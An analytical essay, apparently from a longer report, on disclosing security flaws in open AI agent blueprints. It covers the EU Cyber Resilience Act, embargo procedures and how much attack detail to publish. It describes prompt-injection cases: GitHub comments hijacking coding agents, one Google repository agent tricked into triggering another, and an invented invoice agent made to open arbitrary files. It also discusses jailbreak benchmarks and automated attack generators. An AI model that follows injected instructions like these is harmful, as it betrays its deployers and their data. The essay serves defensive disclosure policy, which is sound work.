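### When a free blueprint falls under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Its reporting duties were set to apply from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027. These dates and the terms below come from the Act as adopted in 2024, so a publisher should check for later amendments.

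A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users. The deadlines apply only to exploited flaws, so a researcher's report of an unexploited flaw does not start them. Informing users is hard for a blueprint's publisher, who may have no better option than a public notice.

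Open-source software is generally outside the Act if its maker does not monetise it. A free blueprint can still count as a product if its publisher makes money from it by charging for support or by using it to bring customers to a paid platform.

NVIDIA's 2024 blueprints were free to download, but production use went through the company's paid software platform, so the case that the Act would cover a blueprint offered on those terms is strong. The case is weaker for AI-Q when a deployer runs it without NVIDIA hardware and with another company's model. Anthropic's reference servers, which the Model Context Protocol project offers as educational examples, are probably further outside the Act's scope. These are inferences from the general test, and regulators or courts could decide differently.

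The Act also lets a company release unfinished software for testing if a visible notice states that the software does not comply. NVIDIA's warning on NemoClaw resembles such a notice, but the allowance lasts only as long as the testing requires. A permanent "not for production" label would be much harder to defend on code that people widely use in production.

A company that builds a product from a blueprint and sells it in the EU is itself a manufacturer. It is responsible for the flaws it inherited, and if it finds one in a component, it must tell whoever maintains that component. This could give publishers reports from the people who run the copies, which they now lack. But a company that uses its copy only internally is not putting a product on the market, so many derived deployments would fall outside these duties.

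The Act could also create more copies. Aniszczyk and colleagues expect its fines and short deadlines to lead manufacturers to fork projects whose maintainers respond too slowly. Each fork may be safer at first, but users may not know which version is being maintained.

### Flaws in model behaviour

All these rules assume an identifiable flaw in a particular version of some software. The AI-Q tests produced results with no faulty line of code to correct, such as a model often agreeing to write about methamphetamine production when the request came through a research assistant.

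In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a reporting system for such cases. Researchers would use a standard form to identify the AI system, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and describe the harm it could do. AI companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not only security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to other companies whose systems might share the flaw.

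The third part matters most for blueprints. The same hostile text can work on models from several makers, and one maker has little reason to warn its competitors' customers. A central body could warn them, and could also tell the publishers of blueprints that use the affected models. But like CERT, it could not write to deployers whom nobody has identified. A behavioural report also needs a success rate and the exact model and settings.

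### Reports that end without an advisory

Security researchers sometimes complain that AI companies pay for a report, fix the problem and tell nobody. A disclosure in April 2026 supports this complaint. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how Aonan Guan, with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, used GitHub comments to take control of AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Logan Kelly reports on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed sum. Citing The Register and The Next Web, Kelly adds that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier.

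The missing notice matters because many projects pin these tools, meaning they stay on one version until somebody changes it. Their scanners would have flagged the vulnerable version if it had a CVE record. Without one, a team could keep running it as long as everything seemed to work.

Google's handling of two reports from the company Pillar Security is a more complicated example. The reports concerned the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which developers use to build agents. Google also ran its own agents there to help manage the project. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that one agent read every proposed code change, including those from strangers. Another acted only on comments from trusted project members. But the first agent posted its comments through a trusted account, so a stranger could get it to post the comment that started the second.

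An attacker could then have edited other people's comments and made a malicious change look as if it had passed review. Lisichkin demonstrated this on a replica with his own accounts. He calls it the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The production system had the flaw, but he did not run the demonstration there. He also found signs that other people were already trying to manipulate Google's agent.

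He reported the flaw on 2 June 2026, and Google accepted the report the next day. On 9 July Google confirmed that it had hardened the repository, but it declined to pay a reward because a person would still have had to approve the malicious change. It credited him on a public page instead. Google may be right not to pay, since the last step did depend on deceiving a maintainer.

The second report, on 5 June, was more serious. Google had just added agents that analysed reported problems and wrote fixes, and anyone who opened an issue could have made the fix-writing agent run commands. That would have exposed a long-lived access key and a key to a Google Cloud project. By 2 July the affected workflows were gone, and on 21 July Google confirmed the fix. It judged the impact to be lower than it looked because code had to pass another internal review before entering the product. When Lisichkin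 published his account on 3 August, Google had not yet decided on a reward.

Lisichkin's account mentions no CVE identifier or advisory for either flaw. Most ADK users did not need one, because the flaws were in the automation around the repository, not in the package they had installed, so they had nothing to update. But developers often copy configuration files, and those who had copied Google's workflow files into their own repositories needed a notice, because their agents could have the same weakness and no scanner would check for it.

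Google's ADK does receive public advisories when the flaw is in the package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-344* (2026), dated 29 June, records a flaw that let a stranger run code on servers using ADK. It gives a severity score of 9.3 and lists the affected versions. Google was handling Lisichkin's reports in the same month. Whether a flaw received a public advisory seems to have depended more on the kind of flaw than on any general policy of secrecy.

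The other cases are also mixed. Flaws in Anthropic's Git server, NVIDIA's NemoClaw and all four of the agent platforms attacked or repaired in 2025 and 2026 had CVE identifiers. The flaw in Anthropic's SQLite server apparently had none, and Microsoft disclosed AutoJack publicly without one. Large vendors have repeatedly settled reports without an advisory, particularly when the flaw involved prompt injection or a workflow. How often they do so is unknown, because a quietly settled report becomes public only if the finder writes about it.

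### A procedure for blueprints

The procedure below combines these rules, studies and cases, and is not an existing standard. Its example is an invented blueprint, with 5,000 forks on GitHub, for an agent that reads supplier invoices and prepares payments. A researcher working on a private copy finds that an instruction hidden in an invoice can make the agent open any file on the server.

**1. Classify the flaw.** One attack often combines several problems, and different people have to fix them.

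| Kind of flaw | In the example | Who can repair it | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | The tool that opens attachments does not check file paths | The publisher, then each deployer | Advisory with a CVE identifier |
| Unsafe default | The sample settings accept connections from any network without a sign-in | The publisher for new copies, each deployer for existing ones | Advisory, with a CVE identifier if the numbering body accepts it |
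| Model behaviour | The model follows instructions hidden in an invoice | Nobody completely, though the model's maker, the publisher and deployers can all reduce the risk | Flaw report with the model, settings and success rate |
| Deployer's mistake | One company runs the agent from an administrator's account | That company | Private message to the company |

Checking the file path would stop this attack even when the model follows a hidden instruction, so the publisher should not wait for a model that resists all such instructions.

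The researcher tells the publisher first, then the major forks and registries. On day 0, the researcher reports the flaw through the publisher's private channel, with a demonstration, a proposed patch and a test. The publisher confirms the flaw and immediately requests a CVE identifier, because GitHub is now slow to assign them.

There are far fewer people to contact than there are forks. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus found 1,614 projects vulnerable to a recent OpenSSL flaw. Only 132 remained after they grouped forks of the same project, and 64 of those had changed in the previous 18 months. At the same proportions, the 5,000 forks would include about 410 independent projects, about 200 of them active. If 1.7% to 11.6% of the active projects have a security policy, the publisher would find a contact for between 3 and 23 of them. These figures are only rough, because OpenSSL is very different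 from an agent blueprint.

The publisher therefore tells about ten parties before publication, including a cloud company that maintains its own version and a manufacturer that sells the agent on an appliance. Telling all 200 would make a leak much more likely. If each party had an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with ten parties and 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, with 200. A package registry needs to know in advance only if the publisher has lost control of a package or stopped responding.

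**3. The parties agree on a date.** The publisher has a tested fix by day 20, shares it with the ten parties, and sets publication for day 30. It keeps the fix out of the public repository until then, because attackers can use a fix to find the flaw. The forks also have to wait, because an early fix in one of them would end the embargo for everyone. In the 2023 study, Reid, Rahkema and Walden found that about 16% of the copied flaws that were eventually fixed were fixed in the copy before the original.

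If attackers start using the flaw, the publisher releases whatever it has that day, even if it is only a workaround. If the publisher never answers, the researcher asks CERT to coordinate and publishes within 45 days. A longer wait is justified only if it lets more deployers protect themselves, for example when a cloud company needs another week to update its customers' systems.

**4. The advisory should include a fix, a workaround and a way to recognise copies.** A deployer should be able to act on it without understanding the whole attack. In the example, the workaround is to switch off the attachment tool. The fix is a small patch with no other changes, so people can merge it without taking a year of new features.

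Deployers may not know which version they copied, so the advisory gives them several ways to find out. It names the commits that introduced and fixed the flaw. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) points out that a fork made between the two will most likely stay vulnerable until its owner merges the fix. For copies without a Git history, the advisory lists the digital fingerprints of the vulnerable files, which identify exact copies whatever the product is called. Neither method works on a file the deployer has edited, so the researcher's test checks whether the attachment tool refuses a harmless file outside its permitted folder.

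These identifiers also help attackers find vulnerable public copies, but a competent attacker could learn what to search for from the fix alone. A deployer with a renamed copy may have no other way of knowing that it has the flaw. On day 60 the publisher runs the same search and writes privately to any active project that still has the flaw and has given a security contact. It should not expect much from the others, since only eight of the 82 projects that were offered a libpng patch acted within two weeks.

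**5. Abandoned packages.** If the blueprint's first version is still available as a package that the publisher no longer maintains, archiving the source code is not enough. People kept downloading Anthropic's Postgres server after its source code was archived. The publisher should release a final corrected version, mark the package as deprecated in the registry with a link to the replacement, and remove the old name from every sample configuration. If the publisher is unwilling to release a fix, the deprecation notice should name the flaw, because a busy deployer is more likely to act on "lets a hostile invoice read any file on your server" than on "no longer maintained".

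## How much of an attack to publish

Deployers who read the advisory for the invoice agent need enough detail to fix their copies, but attackers can read it too. Coordinated disclosure determines who learns of a flaw first, but not how much of the attack is eventually made public. That can range from a single percentage to a program that carries out attacks by itself.

### Five levels of detail

The least a finder can publish is an aggregate result, for example that hidden instructions in invoices worked in 30% of tests. This warns deployers that they have a problem, but it doesn't tell them what to change. An attacker learns at most which product to try first. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly aggregate results. It tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, with prompts meant to get past the models' safeguards, and unsafe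 answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Nobody could repeat an attack from those two numbers.

Naming the class of flaw and its location is more useful. In the invoice agent, the tool that opens attachments does not check file paths. A deployer who knows this can repair the tool or switch it off, but an attacker no longer has to search for the weak point. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what defenders gain. The researchers had AI agents repair flaws in five software environments that had no public solutions. Hints about where to look in the source code raised the average repair score by 0.11 to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, in three of the environments and made no difference in the other two.

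A test scenario, such as a threat snapshot in the AI-Q study, describes an attack without its exact text. Deployers can use it to build a test for their own version of the agent. Attackers can use it to skip the planning, but they still have to write text that works.

Publishing the payload lets deployers run the exact attack before and after a repair, but it also lets attackers use it without understanding why it works. Payloads also convince sceptical publishers, as happened with Anthropic's Git server, but a finder can show one to the publisher privately.

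An automated attack tool writes new payloads for each target, even when a deployer has changed the prompts or the model. Deployers can use it to test their modified systems properly, but attackers can also use it to adapt their attacks to each copy, with much less skill than this used to take.

AI has reduced the difference between some of these levels. If a model can turn an advisory into a working exploit within hours, withholding the payload protects deployers for only those hours.

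### What the finders released

| Case | Finder | Fix at publication | Copies the publisher could reach | Detail released | Attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | NVIDIA and Lakera | Partial defences | No list of deployers | Scenarios, scores and run traces, but no attack generator | None |
| SQLite server | Trend Micro | Unofficial patch to apply by hand | None automatically | Worked example of an attack | None |
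| Postgres server | An outside researcher, then Datadog | In the source code and Zed's fork | Package users, but Anthropic released no corrected package | Working demonstration | None |
| Git server | Cyata | Yes | Package users, not forks | How each flaw works and how to run code | None |
| NemoClaw's model server | fdzdev, then Oasis Security | Linux and macOS only | Users who update | Attack steps and a harmless demonstration | None |
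| AutoGen teams | Triedman and colleagues | No | No list of deployers | Payload text in an appendix | None |
| AutoJack | Microsoft | In the source code only | Users who follow the source code | How the flaw works and a demonstration | None |
| PraisonAI | – | Yes, though possibly not yet as a package | Users who update | Advisory naming the exposed functions | A scan within four hours |
| Langflow | – | Date not given | Users who update | Advisory naming the vulnerable function | Attempts within 20 hours, then theft from decoys |
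| Flowise | Kim SooHyun | Yes | Users who update | Advisory | Attempts about seven months later |

The amount of published detail did not predict attacks in these cases. The Postgres server had a working demonstration but no recorded attacks, while Langflow had no public demonstration and drew attempts within a day. What mattered more was probably how much work an attacker still had to do. PraisonAI and Langflow were so easy to exploit that the name of the vulnerable function was nearly as useful as a payload, whereas an attack on the Postgres server normally had to go through an agent.

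The "none" entries are weak evidence, however, because an attack on a private system may leave no public trace.

### When publication helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a general way to judge whether publishing research reduces misuse or adds to it. They were responding to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security.

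OpenAI's critics took their arguments from the same field, saying that attackers could build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy does not work. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI had waited several months.

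Shevlane and Dafoe object that software security is unusually well suited to openness. To judge whether another field is similar, they ask what publication changes for attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, and nothing if they can't use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it. Ready-made exploit code widens this zone to include people with hardly any skill.

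The same questions apply to defenders. Publication also helps them more if it brings in new people to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution is easy to deliver to everyone who needs it. Researchers can make a release favour defenders more by preparing protective tools, as Pasquini and colleagues did when they turned their own manipulation techniques into a free program that defends against AI-driven attacks.

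Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make about publishing. They reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasons this way, everything will be published. This is a good test for papers on attacks, since the writers of each can plausibly claim to add only a little to what is already public.

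The answers to most of these questions favor publishing ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often write a complete patch within weeks, updates carry it to users automatically, and attackers could probably have found the flaw alone. The case for publishing flaws in locks is weak. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building.

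Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. No software patch can stop employees from trusting a voice that sounds like their boss's. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than it does with computer security research. They leave out other benefits of open science, such as faster progress and public scrutiny of laboratories.

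Their examples are of people misusing a working AI system, whereas an attack on a blueprint exploits a weakness in somebody else's agent, so their conclusion does not carry over directly to blueprints. The questions they ask still apply, and the answers depend on the kind of flaw.

### A coding error and a prompt injection

The missing path check in the invoice agent can be fully fixed in a few lines, and attackers could probably find the error themselves. Both points seem to favor publication. But Shevlane and Dafoe's case for openness about software flaws assumes that fixes are easy to distribute, as they are for a web browser. Copies of a blueprint have to be fixed one by one, like the locks in a building. Secrecy is still a poor answer, because a publisher cannot repair public code without showing the repair.

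AI agents may not use the published details equally well for attack and repair. Heldt and colleagues gave three combinations of agent software and model the same crash diagnostics for 209 publicly known memory flaws. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 and repaired 178. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex attacked 161 and repaired 175, but that difference could be due to chance. An attack counted as successful if it reproduced the exploit's observable signs, which can be much easier than taking over a machine. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that published details help people writing patches more than they help attackers.

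A repair can also stop the published exploit but fail against another. In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues examined 524 periods between code changes when the original exploit no longer worked. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them, about 18%. The periods are not independent and some cover work in progress, so this is not the failure rate of finished patches. Still, the result suggests that the test in an advisory should check the general rule instead of one payload that a narrow patch could block.

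Prompt injection often has no complete fix, so a payload may keep working after the blueprint's publisher has done all it can. The payload's exact wording is also less useful to deployers than the attack scenario, which shows them which tools and permissions to restrict. A filter that recognises one published sentence may miss a paraphrase.

On the other hand, attackers already have plenty of text to work with. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, merges the attack instructions from twenty public datasets into one collection. Where possible, it separates the reusable wording from the particular goal, which helps researchers but also anyone who wants to insert a new goal. Working attacks are not scarce either. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that most agents broke a policy in nearly all the tested behaviours within about 10 to 100 attempts. Those attempts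 used attacks that had already worked for contestants, so a beginner would need more attempts.

Publishing one more generic payload therefore changes little. A payload tuned to a popular blueprint could do far more damage, as the tests on AutoGen suggest. The finder of such an injection could publish the scenario, the model, the success rate and the measures that contain the damage, but give the tuned text only to the blueprint's publisher and the model's maker. If a coding error has a patch, its location and a harmless test can be published with the patch. A competent attacker then gains little from the payload, but withholding it may slow down less skilled attackers.

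### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. A blueprint has N copies. If the finder publishes the flaw, deployers protect a share f of them. If the finder keeps it secret, attackers discover it unaided with probability q. Suppose that attackers who know the flaw attack every unprotected copy, and that no copy is protected while the flaw is secret. The expected number of copies lost is then:

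- without publication: qN
- with publication: (1 − f)N

Publishing is better when (1 − f)N < qN, that is, when f > 1 − q. With 5,000 copies, the results are as follows.

| Share protected (f) | Chance of unaided discovery (q) | Losses without publication | Losses with publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| 0.6, with advance notice | 0.5 | 2,500 | 2,000 |

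At f = 0.3, publication reduces losses only if q, the chance that attackers find the flaw themselves, is above 70%. If advance notice raises f to 0.6, the threshold falls to 40%. Better AI tools for finding flaws raise q, which strengthens the case for publishing, but they also leave less time for the advance notice that makes publishing safer.

An f of 0.6 may be hard to reach. In the 2023 study of copied files, f was only 0.033, and at that level publication would reduce losses only if q were above 0.967. Active deployments should do better than the mostly tiny projects in that study. Private notice can also fail if a vendor has no channel for receiving it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

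The basic model treats publication as all or nothing. To compare levels of detail, let a be the share of unprotected copies that attackers actually reach, so that losses are (1 − f)aN. Suppose naming the class of flaw gives a = 0.5 and adding the payload gives a = 0.8. With f at 0.3, losses rise from 1,750 to 2,800. To bring losses back to 1,750, publishing the payload would have to lead enough deployers to act that f rose to about 0.56. That might happen when people doubt that a flaw is real, but a clear advisory with a test could convince many of them too.

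The model leaves out timing. Attackers who fail to find a flaw this year may find it next year, so secrecy often only delays the loss, although some copies will have gone out of use by then. The model also treats the loss of every copy as equally severe, and it omits the lessons that help other designers avoid the same mistake, which may be the largest benefit of publishing a flaw in a widely copied design. On the other hand, the loss from secrecy may be less than qN, because criminals who discover a flaw alone may attack only a few valuable targets to avoid attention.

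### What recent attack papers release

Researchers with similar material have made very different choices. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) comes from a contest in which people tried to deceive a simulated email assistant. The organisers published all 370,724 submissions from the first phase and 90,916 from the second, under a licence that allows almost any use. They acknowledge that the data could help people build stronger attacks, but point out that attacks succeeded less often in the second phase, which they take as a sign that such data improves defences. That may be right, but the organisers could have learned from the submissions without publishing them.

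*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) has a stronger case for openness. Its dataset contains about 15,300 injection texts collected from live websites, so they were already public. The authors also sent the relevant ones to model providers and shared them with companies that build defences. They argue that developers could not test and repair their agents without the actual prompts. Collecting the texts in one place still saves an attacker some work, but much less than publishing a new attack would.

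Other researchers release different parts of their material to different groups. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition. Anyone can download the testing software, which comes without the attack texts. The AI companies that took part receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, while the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, receive all the competition data. The organisers also run the full benchmark for others on request. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a more restrictive plan to keep its 4,700 attacks behind a private leaderboard.

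The competition organisers published some of the attacks on open-weight models. Maple and colleagues would be more cautious, because nobody can centrally patch a model that people have downloaded. Attackers can already practise on an open-weight model in private, so a published attack helps them less. But a company that runs such a model inside a copied blueprint stays exposed until it changes the model or the design, so the caution seems justified for blueprints.

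The policies on automated tools are the least consistent. In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) promise to release their code and the best attack systems it designed, which they say succeeded on every test request against GPT-5.1. They will also release a collection of failed prompts, which is much less risky than releasing systems that write successful ones. In their ethics statement, they concede that the work might make sophisticated attacks easier but assert that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The statement does not cover whether a fix exists for the affected models or how defenders would get one.

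*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) recommends releasing software in a form "consistent with responsible disclosure". It also says that the code is in the supplementary material, but doesn't explain how this meets the recommendation. Ghosh and colleagues released the AI-Q traces but not Lakera's generator. Commercial interest explains this choice at least as well as caution does.

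### Reproducible research and restricted access

Publishing results lets outsiders find mistakes. Readers could detect the apparent errors in the AI-Q and AutoGen papers from the detailed scores the researchers published, without needing a payload. Publishing detailed scores may therefore provide much of the benefit of openness at a modest risk.

Some checks need the attack payloads. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether a defence held because it was good or because the attacks were weak, or whether an automated judge misread the results. Heldt and colleagues withheld the names of their five nonpublic environments, the private test inputs and the detailed scoring rules. This was reasonable because some of the flaws had no patch at the time of testing, but it means outsiders cannot repeat that part of the study.

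Maple and colleagues make the fullest case for restricted access. Nobody can take a publication back, so they assess each item by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. They withhold the identity of the attacks, the altered prompts and the code, but publish the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. They also restrict access because developers can train a model to refuse published test prompts, which raises its score without making it safer against anything else.

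They also withhold each model's results for individual types of harm because these are not yet accurate enough. They had only 24 starting prompts for each type, and their automated judge made too many errors for them to give proper margins of error. The researchers expect to publish the results once the measurements are good enough, because child-safety experts told them that results for each model would be useful to organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation.

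Under their policy, authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full record, including prompts, responses and human judgements. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. That is better than no review, but a member is not fully independent, and employees of NVIDIA and Microsoft, which publish models and agents themselves, helped write the paper. Restricted access is a good substitute for publication only if it is open to people with no stake in the result, including those who expect to find fault.

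Most deployers would not qualify under any of these arrangements, which give the attack data to AI companies and government institutes. Testing on request would better suit a hospital that runs a copied agent. The hospital could submit a private copy of its agent with invented records and learn which attack scenarios succeeded, without seeing the payloads. Someone would have to pay for this service, and the obvious candidate is a publisher that earns money from the people who use its blueprint.
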